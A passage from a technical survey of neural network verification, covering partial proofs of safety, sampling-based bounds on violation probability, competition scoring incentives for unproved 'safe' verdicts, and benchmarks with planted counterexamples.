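At width 1 there are eight squares. The four with y ≤ 3 have upper bounds between 11 and 14, so the program proves them safe. The other four have upper bounds between 15 and 18, and the outputs at their midpoints range from 11.5 to 14.5. The program has found neither a counterexample nor a covering proof, so its verdict is "unknown", with a proven share of 50 per cent.

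At width 0.5 the program proves 24 of 32 squares safe, which raises the proven share to 75 per cent. But the verdict is now "violated", because the midpoint (5.75, 4.75) gives an output of 15.25.

| Width | Squares | Proved safe | Violating midpoint | Undecided | Proven share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 24 | 1 | 7 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 128 | 112 | 4 | 12 | 87.5% |
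| 0.01 | 80,000 | 77,296 | 2,500 | 204 | 96.62% |

The true safe share is 31/32, or 96.875 per cent, and the proven share approaches it from below. When the width w is small, the gap between the two shares is about w/4.

At width 0.5, the square with the violating midpoint has the same area as the true violating triangle. But a quarter of the square is safe, and a quarter of the triangle lies in the next square, which is still undecided. To prove that a whole square violates the property, the program needs a lower bound of at least 15. At width 0.01 it finds such a bound for 2,352 squares, or 2.94 per cent of the domain, so the safe share must lie between 96.62 and 97.06 per cent.

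A high proven share does not indicate which verdict is more likely. At width 0.01, the program proves 99.9975 per cent of the domain for the true claim "at most 16" and 99.995 per cent for the false claim "less than 16".

### Proving part of a box

So far a box has counted as proved only if all of it was safe. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can also prove part of a box safe. It approximates a preimage, which is the set of all inputs in the domain that lead to a given set of outputs. If those are the outputs the property allows, the preimage is the safe region.

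For each box, PREMAP computes a linear formula that never exceeds the distance between the output and the limit. The property holds wherever this formula is positive, so a flat cut separates the proved part of the box from the rest. The proved parts together form an inner approximation of the safe region. A second formula that never falls below the distance gives an outer approximation, and everything outside it violates the property. On the toy network, both formulas would be 15 − x − 2y, and PREMAP would find the entire safe region without splitting.

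On other networks, PREMAP splits the box where it expects to gain the most volume, based on samples. It stops when the approximation reaches a target volume or after a maximum number of rounds. The approximation is valid whenever PREMAP stops, and the time available affects only its size.

An unfinished search can still establish whether at least a proportion p of the domain satisfies the property. Zhang and colleagues set p to 90 per cent for three controllers. Their tool, PREMAP, took 5.6 seconds to prove 90.8 per cent of the domain safe for a network that advises pilots on vertical collision avoidance. It took 12 seconds to reach 90 per cent for a network that balances a pole, and 429 seconds for one that lands a spacecraft. PREMAP stops when it reaches the target, so the true safe shares may be higher.

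Most of their other results are for "coverage", the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the exact preimage. Coverage differs from the proven share because its denominator leaves out the unsafe inputs. On the toy network, a proven share of 75 per cent is a coverage of about 77 per cent. On a digit classifier, PREMAP reached its coverage target of 75 per cent when every pixel could change by up to 0.09, but it reached only 21 per cent when an 8-by-7 patch in a corner of the image could change arbitrarily.

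The exact volume is usually unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it by sampling. The sampling error matters most when coverage is close to 100 per cent. On one digit problem, αβ-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100 per cent coverage after three seconds. Zhang and colleagues qualify that figure as "up to sampling error". A thin region that no sample hits could still be unproved, so the figure does not justify an answer of "safe".

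### What counts as analysed

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, use a width threshold in Libra, a fairness verifier. They define a network that classifies people as fair if changing only a sensitive input, such as age, never changes the result. Libra halves boxes along the other inputs until it can prove a box fair at once or the box has few enough undecided ReLUs for a more computationally intensive exact analysis. If a box reaches the minimum size first, Libra sets it aside, and the user can resume the analysis there later with a larger budget.

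Libra reports the share of the domain that it has analysed, including any regions where it found bias. Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that decides on credit applications. The requested amount and the applicant's age are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the minimum region size is 0.25. Libra analyses all amounts up to 0.75 and sets the rest aside, so it has analysed 75 per cent of the domain. But it finds bias for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, so only 54 per cent of the domain is proved fair, while 21 per cent is biased and 25 per cent is undecided.

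The analysed share depends heavily on how tight the bounds are. The next table compares interval bounds with DeepPoly, which computes tighter linear bounds, on one credit-screening network with 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons. The times are from a 12-core machine in 2019.

| Minimum size | Analysed with intervals | Time | Analysed with DeepPoly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.28% | 8 s | 69.79% | 3 min |
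| 0.25 | 59.09% | 55 min | 98.26% | 14 min |
| 0.125 | 97.13% | 3 h 34 min | 99.99% | 19 min |
| None | 100% | 6 h 13 min | 100% | 17 min |

For the same network and the same minimum size of 0.5, the share of the domain proved safe is either 15 or 70 per cent, depending on the bounds. A low share may therefore mean only that the bounds are loose.

### Shares that are only probable

Other programs report a share of the domain, but the figure is correct only with high probability. The ProVe family includes both kinds. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the original ProVe, which splits the domain, computes interval bounds and adds up the sizes of the boxes that violate the property. The paper expresses this total as a percentage of the domain, called the violation rate.

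*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute this rate exactly with any complete verifier. For each box, the verifier looks for an input that violates the property and for one that satisfies it. If it finds both, the program halves the box. Otherwise the whole box either satisfies or violates the property. On the toy network, the halving would never end if the inputs were real numbers, because the slanted line x + 2y = 15 would always cross some box. The paper therefore assumes a finite grid of inputs.

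Even then, the exact count took more than three hours for networks with only two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. It did not finish within 24 hours on any network they list with five or more inputs, including those from ACAS Xu. They also prove that counting violations is #P-complete, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely to exist.

Their alternative, CountingProVe, estimates the rate as follows:

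1. Try an exact count on the current box for a fraction of a second.
2. If it doesn't finish, cut the box where sampled violations divide roughly in half, keep one side at random and try again.
3. When a count finishes after s cuts, multiply the violating volume by 2^s, because each violation had a 1 in 2^s chance of remaining in the box.
4. Divide the result by 2^β, for a small safety factor β.

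On average, a run returns the true rate divided by 2^β. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a given multiple of its average, so a run overestimates the rate with probability at most 2^−β. CountingProVe takes the lowest result of t runs, which is too high only if all of them are, so the probability falls to at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is below 1 per cent. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the rate.

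For property 2 on ACAS Xu network 2_1, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 0.45 and 5.01 per cent after about four hours. The interval does not show where the violations are, so an engineer cannot use it to decide which inputs to avoid.

ε-ProVe does return a list of boxes, but it doesn't prove them safe. In the experiments by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, it drew 3,500 samples from each box and labelled the box safe if all of them satisfied the property. It split boxes with mixed results until they reached a preset precision, and left any that were still mixed out of the safe set. The guarantee is that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of each returned box violates the property.

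For network 2_1, ε-ProVe labelled 97.47 per cent of the domain safe in 27 seconds, far faster than CountingProVe. But the label can be wrong, because a box in which one input in 10,000 violates the property still has about a 70 per cent chance of passing the test. Marzari and colleagues used the original ProVe to check all 252 "safe" boxes for one small network and found violations in two, filling 0.031 and 0.049 per cent of their boxes. Both figures are well within what the guarantee allows, but a verifier could not correctly have proved either box safe.

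Later members of the family also give statistical guarantees. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which uses randomised decision trees to propose safe regions and refines them with more samples. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RNN-ProVe, which estimates how much of the space of a recurrent network's internal memory states leads to a violation. In one worked example, about 20,000 queries give an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence. That error would be too large for a network like 2_1, whose violation rate, estimated from a million random samples, is 0.75 per cent.

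### Why 99 per cent proven is not 99 per cent safe in use

A share of the domain's volume equals a probability only if all inputs in the domain are equally likely. Suppose half of all encounters on the toy network fall in the square with x ≥ 5.5 and y ≥ 4.5, spread evenly within it. Three quarters of that square violates the property, so the network fails in at least 37.5 per cent of encounters, although 96.875 per cent of the domain is safe. The network would never fail if aircraft never entered that square or the one next to it.

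The remedy is to weight each box by the probability that an input falls in it. Libra can do this when it measures bias, if the user supplies a distribution. A cruder bound doesn't need the full distribution. If no part of the domain has a probability more than c times its share of the volume, the chance that an input falls outside the proved region is at most c times the unproved share. With 1 per cent unproved and c = 20, that chance could be as high as 20 per cent.

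With many inputs, an unproved region with a small share of the volume can also span a large part of every input's range. With five inputs, a box that spans 40 per cent of each range has about 1 per cent of the volume. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, a box with 1 per cent of the volume can span 99.4 per cent of each pixel's range. Almost all realistic images might lie inside that box, and they would remain unproved even though the search had proved 99 per cent of the pixel space safe.

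The average over the domain doesn't matter if an adversary can choose the input, because a single reachable counterexample is enough, however small the violating region. To rule out an attack, the proved boxes must cover every input that the adversary could produce. A small change to a sensor reading may be harmless if all the possible readings lie in proved boxes, even if only 50 per cent of the whole domain has been proved safe.

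### Using a partial proof

A partial proof is most useful if the program saves the proved boxes, not just their total volume. The system can then check whether the current input lies in a proved box, use the network if it does, and otherwise switch to a simpler controller. Marzari and colleagues suggest building such a shield from known violations, but blocking the network in undecided boxes as well gives a stronger guarantee. If the simpler controller is safe, the combined system is safe on the whole domain, and an adversary can only force it to switch.

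The system will sometimes switch unnecessarily. On the toy network, the boxes from width 0.5 would block the network on 25 per cent of the domain, although only about 3 per cent is unsafe. At width 0.01 they would block 3.38 per cent. This use requires proved boxes, because with ε-ProVe's boxes the system could use the network on an input that violates the property.

A later search can also continue from the saved list of undecided boxes, using a verifier with tighter bounds or more time, as long as the network and the property stay the same.

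Marzari and colleagues also propose using violation rates to choose the safest of several networks. This works only if the intervals for those rates are narrow enough to tell the networks apart. In their main results, the intervals for five ACAS Xu networks on property 2 all overlap between 2.35 and 3.43 per cent, so they don't show which network is safest. The share of the domain proved safe is an even weaker basis on its own, because a network with a lower share may be harder to bound rather than less safe.

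## What failed samples say about the probability of a violation

If a falsifier samples at random from the whole domain and finds no violations, the samples limit how common violations can be but cannot rule them out.

### The 3/N bound

Suppose that counterexamples fill a share p of the domain, and a program draws N inputs independently and uniformly. Each input misses the counterexamples with probability 1 − p, so all N miss them with probability

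(1 − p)^N.

The probability (1 − p)^N equals 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is approximately 3/N because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After N samples without a violation, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/N, or 2 per cent for 150 samples.

The 95 per cent describes the method. If p is above 3/N, a run of N samples finds no violation at most 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that a network with a clean run has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent only changes the 3 to 4.6, but making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

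Three false properties of the toy network show how much the result depends on p:

| Property | Violating share p | Chance that 150 samples find a violation | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 15 | 1/32 | 99.1% | 95 |
| less than 15.98 | 1.25 × 10^-5 | 0.2% | about 240,000 |
| less than 16 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

For the limit of 15, a clean run of 150 samples happens only 0.9 per cent of the time. For 15.98, the violating triangle at the corner (6, 5) has sides of 0.02 and 0.01 and covers an 80,000th of the domain, so a clean run is almost certain. The bound of 2 per cent is then correct, but the property is still false. For 16, the only counterexample is the corner itself. A single point has no area, so p is zero and the bound is correct for any number of samples.

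The bound applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If an engineer can draw realistic encounters instead of uniform samples, the same formula bounds the probability of failure in use.

### Samples from a shrinking box

The derivation requires every sample to have the same chance p of hitting a counterexample, but FFN's samples no longer have that chance once it shrinks the box. In the failing run on the toy network, the first cut left x between 4 and 4.2, where there are no counterexamples. If FFN drew 10,000 more samples there, the formula would give a bound of 0.03 per cent, about a hundredth of the true share.

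Only the first round of each attempt samples from the whole domain. Das and Mohalik used a new seed for every attempt, so the first rounds are independent and we can pool their samples. At the speed and attempt length estimated earlier, one minute on an ACAS Xu network allows about 222,000 samples in 50 attempts, but only 7,500 of them come from first rounds. The valid upper bound on the probability of a violation is therefore 0.04 per cent. Counting every sample would give 0.0014 per cent, which is about 30 times too low.

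A program can avoid most of this loss by still drawing some samples from the whole domain. If each sample comes from the whole domain with probability a, it hits a counterexample with probability at least ap, wherever the box is. If N samples find no counterexample, the bound is then 3/(aN). With a = 1/2 the bound is 6/N, so the program can use half of its samples for a focused search while at most doubling the bound. RACOS, which draws 5 per cent of its samples from the whole domain, would get 60/N.

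*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies the same idea to sets of starting states for a controlled system. The method first explores adaptively to learn where failures are likely, then draws samples from a mixture of the ordinary distribution and one concentrated on those regions. To correct for the oversampling, it weights each sample by its probability density under the ordinary distribution divided by its density under the mixture. If the ordinary distribution makes up a fraction a of the mixture, no weight can exceed 1/a. This limit keeps a single rare sample from dominating the estimate, so the method can give a high-confidence bound on the failure probability even when some samples fail.

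### Deciding when to stop after seeing the results

A program that has found no violation in N samples can use 3/N as an upper bound on p, the probability of a violation, no matter when it stops. The bound is too low only if the first 3/p samples contain no violation, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time under any stopping rule. FFN's timeout therefore doesn't invalidate the bound, even though it doesn't fix the number of restarts in advance.

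Repeated testing raises the chance of wrongly accepting a network when the tests allow some violations. Suppose an engineer will accept a network only if it fails on less than 3 per cent of inputs, and this network fails on exactly 3 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, she could accept it after 99 samples with no violation, 157 with at most one, or 208 with at most two. Each test on its own wrongly accepts the network just under 5 per cent of the time. If she applies them in order to the same growing sample and stops as soon as the network passes one, the error rises to 9.3 per cent. If she keeps adding such tests without limit, she is certain to accept the network eventually.

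Discarding failed runs has a similar effect. Suppose a team retrains its network after every violation and starts a new count, but every version still fails on 3 per cent of inputs. Each version has a 4.9 per cent chance of surviving 99 samples, so the chance that one of up to 20 versions passes is 63 per cent. Dividing the permitted chance of a false pass by the number of versions keeps the overall chance within the original limit. For 20 versions, the team would need about 200 clean samples per version instead of 99.

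Sequential tests let the engineer check the results after every sample. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, she chooses an acceptable violation rate and an unacceptable one, such as 1 per cent and 3 per cent. She tracks how much more likely the results are at 3 per cent than at 1 per cent. This ratio starts at 1. Each violation multiplies it by 3, and each harmless sample multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. She accepts the network once the ratio falls to 1/20.

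If the true rate is 3 per cent or more, the chance that the ratio ever falls that low is at most 5 per cent, however long she continues. She needs 147 samples to accept if she finds no violations, and about 54 more for each violation she finds. If the acceptable rate were zero, a single violation would permanently rule out acceptance, and the test would become the 3/N bound.

### Estimating very rare violations

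Plain sampling needs impractically many samples when p is tiny. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use adaptive multi-level splitting instead, which approaches the violation in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute how close each comes to violating the property.
2. Set a level that the closest tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
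3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again, and move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the property's limit, then multiply the surviving shares of all the stages.

For the toy property "less than 15.98", the levels would be at outputs of about 14.21, 15.43, 15.82 and 15.94. Each level keeps a tenth of the remaining inputs, and an eighth of the last set violates the property. The estimate is 0.1^4 × 0.125 = 1.25 × 10^-5, which is the correct share of violating inputs. No step requires sampling an event with a probability below one in ten.

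On a safe network the level would rise forever without reaching the limit. The same would happen with "less than 16", since no finite number of random steps will land exactly on the corner. Webb and colleagues therefore use the fact that the running estimate can only fall, and have the program stop and return zero when the estimate drops below a preset P_min. In one experiment they set P_min to e^-250, or about 10^-109.

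This rule guarantees only that the program's final estimate would have been below P_min, and the true probability may be higher. The estimates are unbiased if the samples at each level are perfect and the scores have a continuous distribution, but in practice the random steps only approximate such samples. If a small violating region lies far from the inputs kept in the early stages, the program can miss it for the same reason that FFN can. A non-zero estimate proves that the property is false, because the program has found at least one violating input.

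One test of splitting used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network, finding 172 violated and 328 safe. Splitting found a counterexample for every violated property and returned zero for every safe one, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10^10 inputs took about three minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172 violated properties. By the 3/N bound, finding no violation in 10^10 samples limits p to 3 × 10^-10 with 95 per cent confidence, which does not justify an answer of "safe".

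The method also works on networks too large for most verifiers. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling, which took about an hour. But Webb and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable against an adversary, because the counterexamples may have a probability below P_min, or zero.

A newer method of this kind, *SCARCE* (2026), learns from data what rare failures look like, so it doesn't need a hand-written score for how close an input comes to violating the property. This matters for language models, where there is no obvious way to put a number on how close an output comes to breaching a safety policy. The user can also use the results to choose the stage at which to stop, and still report a valid upper bound. The toy network shows why such a bound is possible. Every input that violates "less than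 15.98" has an output above 15.82, so p cannot exceed the share of inputs with outputs above 15.82, which is 0.1 per cent.

### Part-X and its minimum volume

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) combines sampling with a partition of the whole input space, so every region keeps a label, unlike in FFN. The program is for testing systems such as aircraft controllers, but it needs only a function that is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails.

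Within each box, Part-X fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the function between the sampled points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Part-X labels a box as satisfying the requirement if even the pessimistic predictions are positive, and as violating the requirement if even the optimistic ones are negative. It splits the remaining boxes and samples them further, with extra samples where a violation seems likely. Later samples can overturn a label.

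The program stops when it has used up its simulations, or when every box is either labeled or too small to split. The minimum size is a fraction of each input's original range (0.001 in the experiments), so it works for inputs in different units, such as feet and radians.

Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the function is bounded and smooth within regions, that the parameters of the Gaussian processes are known, and that the first samples give a model that passes cross-validation. They then derive a lower limit on the probability that the mislabelled volume stays below a chosen tolerance. It is a product with a factor 1 − δ for each labelled box, where

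δ = (ln(1/q) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n.

Here n is the number of samples in the box, α is the permitted error and q is a probability taken from the model. With n = 30, the minimum in the flight experiment, the last two terms alone make δ at least 0.26. With ten such boxes, the guaranteed probability would fall below 5 per cent, so the formula needs far more samples per box to be useful. The theorem behind the formula also applies to randomly chosen samples, whereas Part-X chooses many of its samples deliberately.

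The measured results are better than the guarantee. In the flight experiment, a simulated F-16 had to recover without hitting the ground, and the inputs were its initial roll, pitch and yaw. For each starting altitude, Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with uniform random sampling.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs with a violation | Random runs with a violation | Lowest point found by Part-X (ft above ground) |
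|---|---|---|---|
| 2300.0 | 50 | 50 | −38.46 |
| 2338.0 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 |
| 2338.2 | 23 | 6 | −0.25 |
| 2338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2400.0 | 0 | 0 | 61.68 |

At 2338.4 feet, 250,000 uniform samples found no violation, which limits the share of the sampled space that violates the requirement to about 0.0012 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Four of 50 Part-X runs did find a violation, so a single run that found no violation would have been weak evidence that none existed.

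Part-X also estimates the size of the violating region, even if it has found no violation. This estimate fell by only 8 per cent when the starting altitude rose from 2338.4 to 2338.5 feet. But the aircraft's lowest altitude in the table rises almost foot for foot with its starting altitude, so it probably always clears the ground from 2338.5 feet. The confidence interval includes zero at both starting altitudes, so the estimate cannot distinguish a very rare violation from none. An engineer can still use the partition to decide where to sample next.

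### Conformal prediction in NNV

NNV's 2025 competition entry included an option based on conformal prediction for larger networks and input sets. Kaulen and colleagues note that, unlike NNV's other proof methods, it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

If the largest output from 150 random inputs to the toy network is 15.6, then with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 2 per cent of all inputs give a larger one. The proof is the same as for the 3/N bound, because if more than 2 per cent did, the 150 samples would probably have included one. An engineer can compare 15.6 with any limit, including one chosen after sampling. Conformal prediction turns this into a general method. It computes a score for each of m calibration samples and uses the ℓ-th smallest as a threshold that a new score will probably not exceed.

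In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), from the group behind NNV, apply it to networks that label every pixel of an image. Such networks can have millions of outputs, and the errors from bounding each output separately would add up to a total too large to be useful, so they build one region for all the outputs together. They take the outputs for 4,000 random changes to an image and form their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. They then measure how far the outputs for 8,000 further changes lie from the hull, and enlarge it by a threshold based on those distances.

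Using separate samples for the two steps keeps the guarantee valid however the program chooses the hull, because the calibration samples don't influence that choice. The importance sampling described above also explores first and certifies afterwards.

With m = 8,000 and the second-largest score as the threshold, the guarantee is that, with 99.7 per cent confidence in the calibration, at least 99.9 per cent of randomly changed images give outputs inside the region. This holds for any network if the calibration samples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Hashemi and colleagues report an average of 18.3 minutes for a street-scene network with 12.5 million parameters, almost a thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and 5.6 minutes for a lung-scan network with 14.8 million. An earlier version of their method, which needed an exact analysis of a small substitute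 network, ran out of time or memory on such problems.

Hashemi and colleagues call a pixel robust if its label stays the same under all permitted changes, but their guarantee covers only random ones. With many inputs, the difference can be large. For example, the sum of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 can reach 784, but random images give about 392, with a standard deviation of about 8. The largest of 8,000 random sums would typically be near 420. A claim that the sum never exceeds 500 would therefore pass any practical number of random tests, although an adversary could violate it by making the image white. A conformal result is useful for random sensor noise, but it shouldn't count as "unsat".

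### Testing the search on networks known to be unsafe

Another way to judge a clean run is to measure how often the same program finds known violations. The splitting method found all 172 in the collision test. If new problems came from the same population as those 172, the 3/N bound would apply with N counting problems instead of samples. We could then say with 95 per cent confidence that the method would miss at most about 1.7 per cent of problems that have a violation.

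Even then, the probability that a network with a clean run is unsafe depends on how common unsafe networks are, as well as on the miss rate. Suppose a falsifier finds 90 per cent of violations. If a quarter of all instances were violated, as for ACAS Xu in the 2025 competition, about 3 per cent of the instances with a clean run would be unsafe, rising to about 9 per cent if half were violated. Nobody knows what share to assume for a new network.

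The population of networks used for calibration is the weaker point. Known-unsafe networks are the ones whose violations somebody found, so their violations are probably easier to find than others. An engineer can also plant a counterexample, for instance by training a network to fail at a chosen input, but then she decides how large and how isolated the violating region is. On the toy network, 150 random samples find the violation of "less than 15" 99.1 per cent of the time and that of "less than 15.98" 0.2 per cent of the time. Using the first rate to calibrate a search for the second violation would be badly misleading, even though the network and the domain are the same.

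The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids the bias towards violations that somebody has already found, because its verdicts are known in advance. Kaulen and colleagues describe 100 instances, half violated and half safe. Each input value may range from 0 to 1, but in a counterexample every value must be exactly 0 or 1. Such points are isolated corners with no volume, as with "less than 16", so uniform random sampling would fail on all 50 violated instances. A program that tested only corners might do very well on the smaller instances and still be poor at finding violations inside the domain of an ACAS Xu network.

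Tests with planted violations are best at exposing faults in a search program. If the program repeatedly misses a large planted region, or finds the counterexample but writes out the wrong numbers, its clean runs are weak evidence that a network has no violation. An engineer can also use these tests to compare programs or settings, by plotting the hit rate against the size of the violation and seeing where the rate begins to fall. But to turn that curve into a probability for a new network, she would have to know the size of a violation she has not found.

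## When a verdict of "safe" is wrong

A program can answer "unsat" even though a counterexample exists. This can happen because the program never had a proof, because its code has a bug, or because rounding errors made a valid method give the wrong answer. The user sees the same "unsat" in all three cases.

### A failed search reported as proof

SobolBox bases its "unsat" verdict on an output range that it has only sampled. The samples come from a Sobol sequence, whose points fill a box more evenly than random points do. In the 2025 version, a local optimiser then widens the range, and Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, compares the range with the property.

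On the toy network, the first eight points of the standard Sobol sequence give outputs of at most 14.75, so none of them violates "less than 15". But an optimiser that starts from the best of these points, (5.75, 4.5), climbs to (6, 5) and finds the counterexample.

This method gives a wrong verdict if the network has a third hidden neuron that computes x − y − 4.9 before its ReLU, and the output adds 200 times its value. The neuron is zero everywhere except in a small triangle at the corner (6, 1). At the corner itself it reaches 0.1 and raises the output from 8 to 28, so the property "at most 20" is now false. But none of the eight points lies in the triangle, and the network's slope outside it is unchanged. The optimiser therefore climbs to (6, 5) as before, the range comes out as [6, 16], and the program answers "unsat". A longer sequence of points would reach this triangle, which fills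 1/1600 of the domain, but the neuron could be active on a much smaller one.

Interval arithmetic avoids this mistake. It gives the third neuron the range [0, 0.1] and the output an upper bound of 42, so the box stays undecided until splitting isolates the corner.

Kaulen and colleagues list SobolBox's official results for each benchmark in the regular track:

| Benchmark | Credited "unsat" | Credited "sat" | Incorrect |
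|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 118 | 43 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 795 | 215 | 21 |
| SAT ReLU | 0 | 10 | 33 |
| Six others | 209 | 49 | 0 |

The last column also counts invalid or missing counterexamples, which probably account for the 33 errors on SAT ReLU. Half of the SAT ReLU instances are safe, so a program that often answered "unsat" there should have got some of them right, but SobolBox got none.

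The description "high-confidence" seems fair on ACAS Xu, where SobolBox made one error, on an instance where five other programs found a counterexample. On the first 45 instances, it typically answered "unsat" after about 2.9 seconds, including 2.7 seconds of startup. PyRAT took 76 seconds to prove one of the same instances.

The description is badly wrong for the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs instead of five. αβ-CROWN reported violations in 647 of the 1,080 problems and proved the other 433 safe, so SobolBox can have been right about 795 safe problems only if αβ-CROWN was wrong about hundreds of them. The 10^-6 tolerance added 382 errors to SobolBox's count, all of them "unsat" answers on this benchmark. No other program lost an "unsat" here through the tolerance, so none had called those 382 problems safe. If the 21 earlier errors were also false "unsat" answers, SobolBox gave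 816 "unsat" answers in all, and 403 of them, or 49 per cent, were wrong.

For 2026, SobolBox's developer combined the local optimiser with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate points move through the domain and share information about the best outputs so far. The new version also searches for counterexamples near each optimum. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 204 "unsat" answers and count two incorrect results. The true number of incorrect results may be higher, because a near miss no longer counts against an "unsat" under the 2026 rules.

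For networks with binary inputs and outputs, the new version has a separate mode that never returns "unsat". Its developer explains that a stochastic search cannot prove that the property holds everywhere. This is correct, but the ordinary mode uses particle swarm optimisation, which is also stochastic, so it should not return "unsat" either.

### When claiming "safe" pays

If a program is right with probability p, and the organisers detect every error, the competition's scoring gives an answer of "unsat" an average of

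10p − 150(1 − p).

The expected score for answering "unsat" is higher than the zero points for "unknown" when p, the probability that "unsat" is correct, is above 150/160, or 93.75 per cent. A program designed to maximise its score should therefore answer "unsat" without a proof whenever p is above that threshold. At the threshold, one such verdict in 16 would be wrong, which an engineer checking whether an aircraft controller is safe would be unlikely to accept.

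The organisers don't detect every error, though. They can show that an "unsat" is wrong only if some program submits a valid counterexample, and until then a false "unsat" earns 10 points like a correct one. If q is the probability that a false "unsat" is exposed, the average becomes

10 − 160q(1 − p).

With q = 1/2, answering "unsat" is worthwhile once that answer is 87.5 per cent likely to be correct. If q is below 1/16, it is worthwhile even when the answer is certain to be wrong.

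On the sentence classifiers, the official scoring exposed at most 21 of SobolBox's 403 apparent errors, or about 5 per cent, which is below 1/16. SobolBox scored 6,950 points there, twice as many as NNV, which had no incorrect results. With the tolerance, SobolBox's total fell to −54,170. But the competition counts a negative benchmark total as zero, so once a program's total on a benchmark is below zero, further wrong verdicts there don't lower its overall score. SobolBox's overall score therefore fell only from 593.3 to 529.0.

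NNV had a similar problem on 200 image-classification problems from the CIFAR-100 data set. It answered "unsat" (safe) on 190 of them and took first place on that benchmark. αβ-CROWN proved 100 safe and got credit for 29 violations. Together, the 190 "unsat" answers and 29 violations exceed the 200 problems by 19, so both answers must have received credit on at least 19 problems. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's verdicts became incorrect, and its score fell from 1,900 points to −1,140.

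These figures imply that NNV answered "safe" on every problem without a known counterexample and on 19 of the 29 that had one. Its conformal prediction option could produce this pattern, because random changes to an image rarely include an adversarial one. Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether NNV used that option here.

The total number of incorrect results is therefore a poor measure of how often a program wrongly answers "unsat", because it leaves out errors nobody exposed and includes faulty counterexamples. It also depends on the competition's problems and rules. NeuralSAT's total rose from 5 in 2025 to 94 in 2026, although the two competition reports list the same version of its code.

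### Networks with planted counterexamples

Testing a verifier properly requires problems with a known counterexample that the verifier's own initial search will not find. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to have such counterexamples.

Most verifiers begin with a gradient attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the box and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If a step leaves the box, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. After a set number of steps, it restarts from another random point.

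The toy network with the third neuron has a counterexample that such an attack can easily miss. Any run that starts outside the small triangle leads to (6, 5), where the output is 16. A run reaches the violation at (6, 1) only if it starts inside the triangle, and 1,000 random restarts have slightly less than a 50% chance of including such a start.

Zhou and colleagues obtain similar blind spots by training. They generate random inputs with random labels, from two classes, and set a box around each one. For half of the inputs, they choose a counterexample close to a corner of the box, with every coordinate shifted by at least 98 per cent of the permitted change. The training then pursues two goals at once:

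- The network should give the wrong class at each planted counterexample.
- It should give the right class at every input that a PGD attack finds during training.

Keeping the planted error conflicts with resisting the attack, because a network that learns to resist the attack tends to correct the error as well. Two techniques make the training work. The loss for the planted point falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so the loss does not reward making the error more conspicuous. The network also trains on the attack's results from the last 300 rounds, so that it still resists earlier attacks. In tests on four settings with ten planted counterexamples each, an average of 5.8 to 10 stayed hidden with the 0.01 cutoff, and at most 1.2 without it. When the network trained on results from only the latest round or the last ten rounds, none stayed hidden.

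After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked each network much harder, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and AutoAttack, a second collection of attacks. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. In one network with 25 inputs, the counterexamples lay on average 0.00026 from an input that the network classified correctly, while the box extended 0.5 in each direction. A cube that reaches 0.00026 from a counterexample in every direction fills at most about 10^-82 of that box. The violating region may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has practically no chance of hitting it.

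The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary problems without planted counterexamples. Otherwise, developers would know that "unsat" was always the wrong answer.

### The bugs that SoundnessBench found

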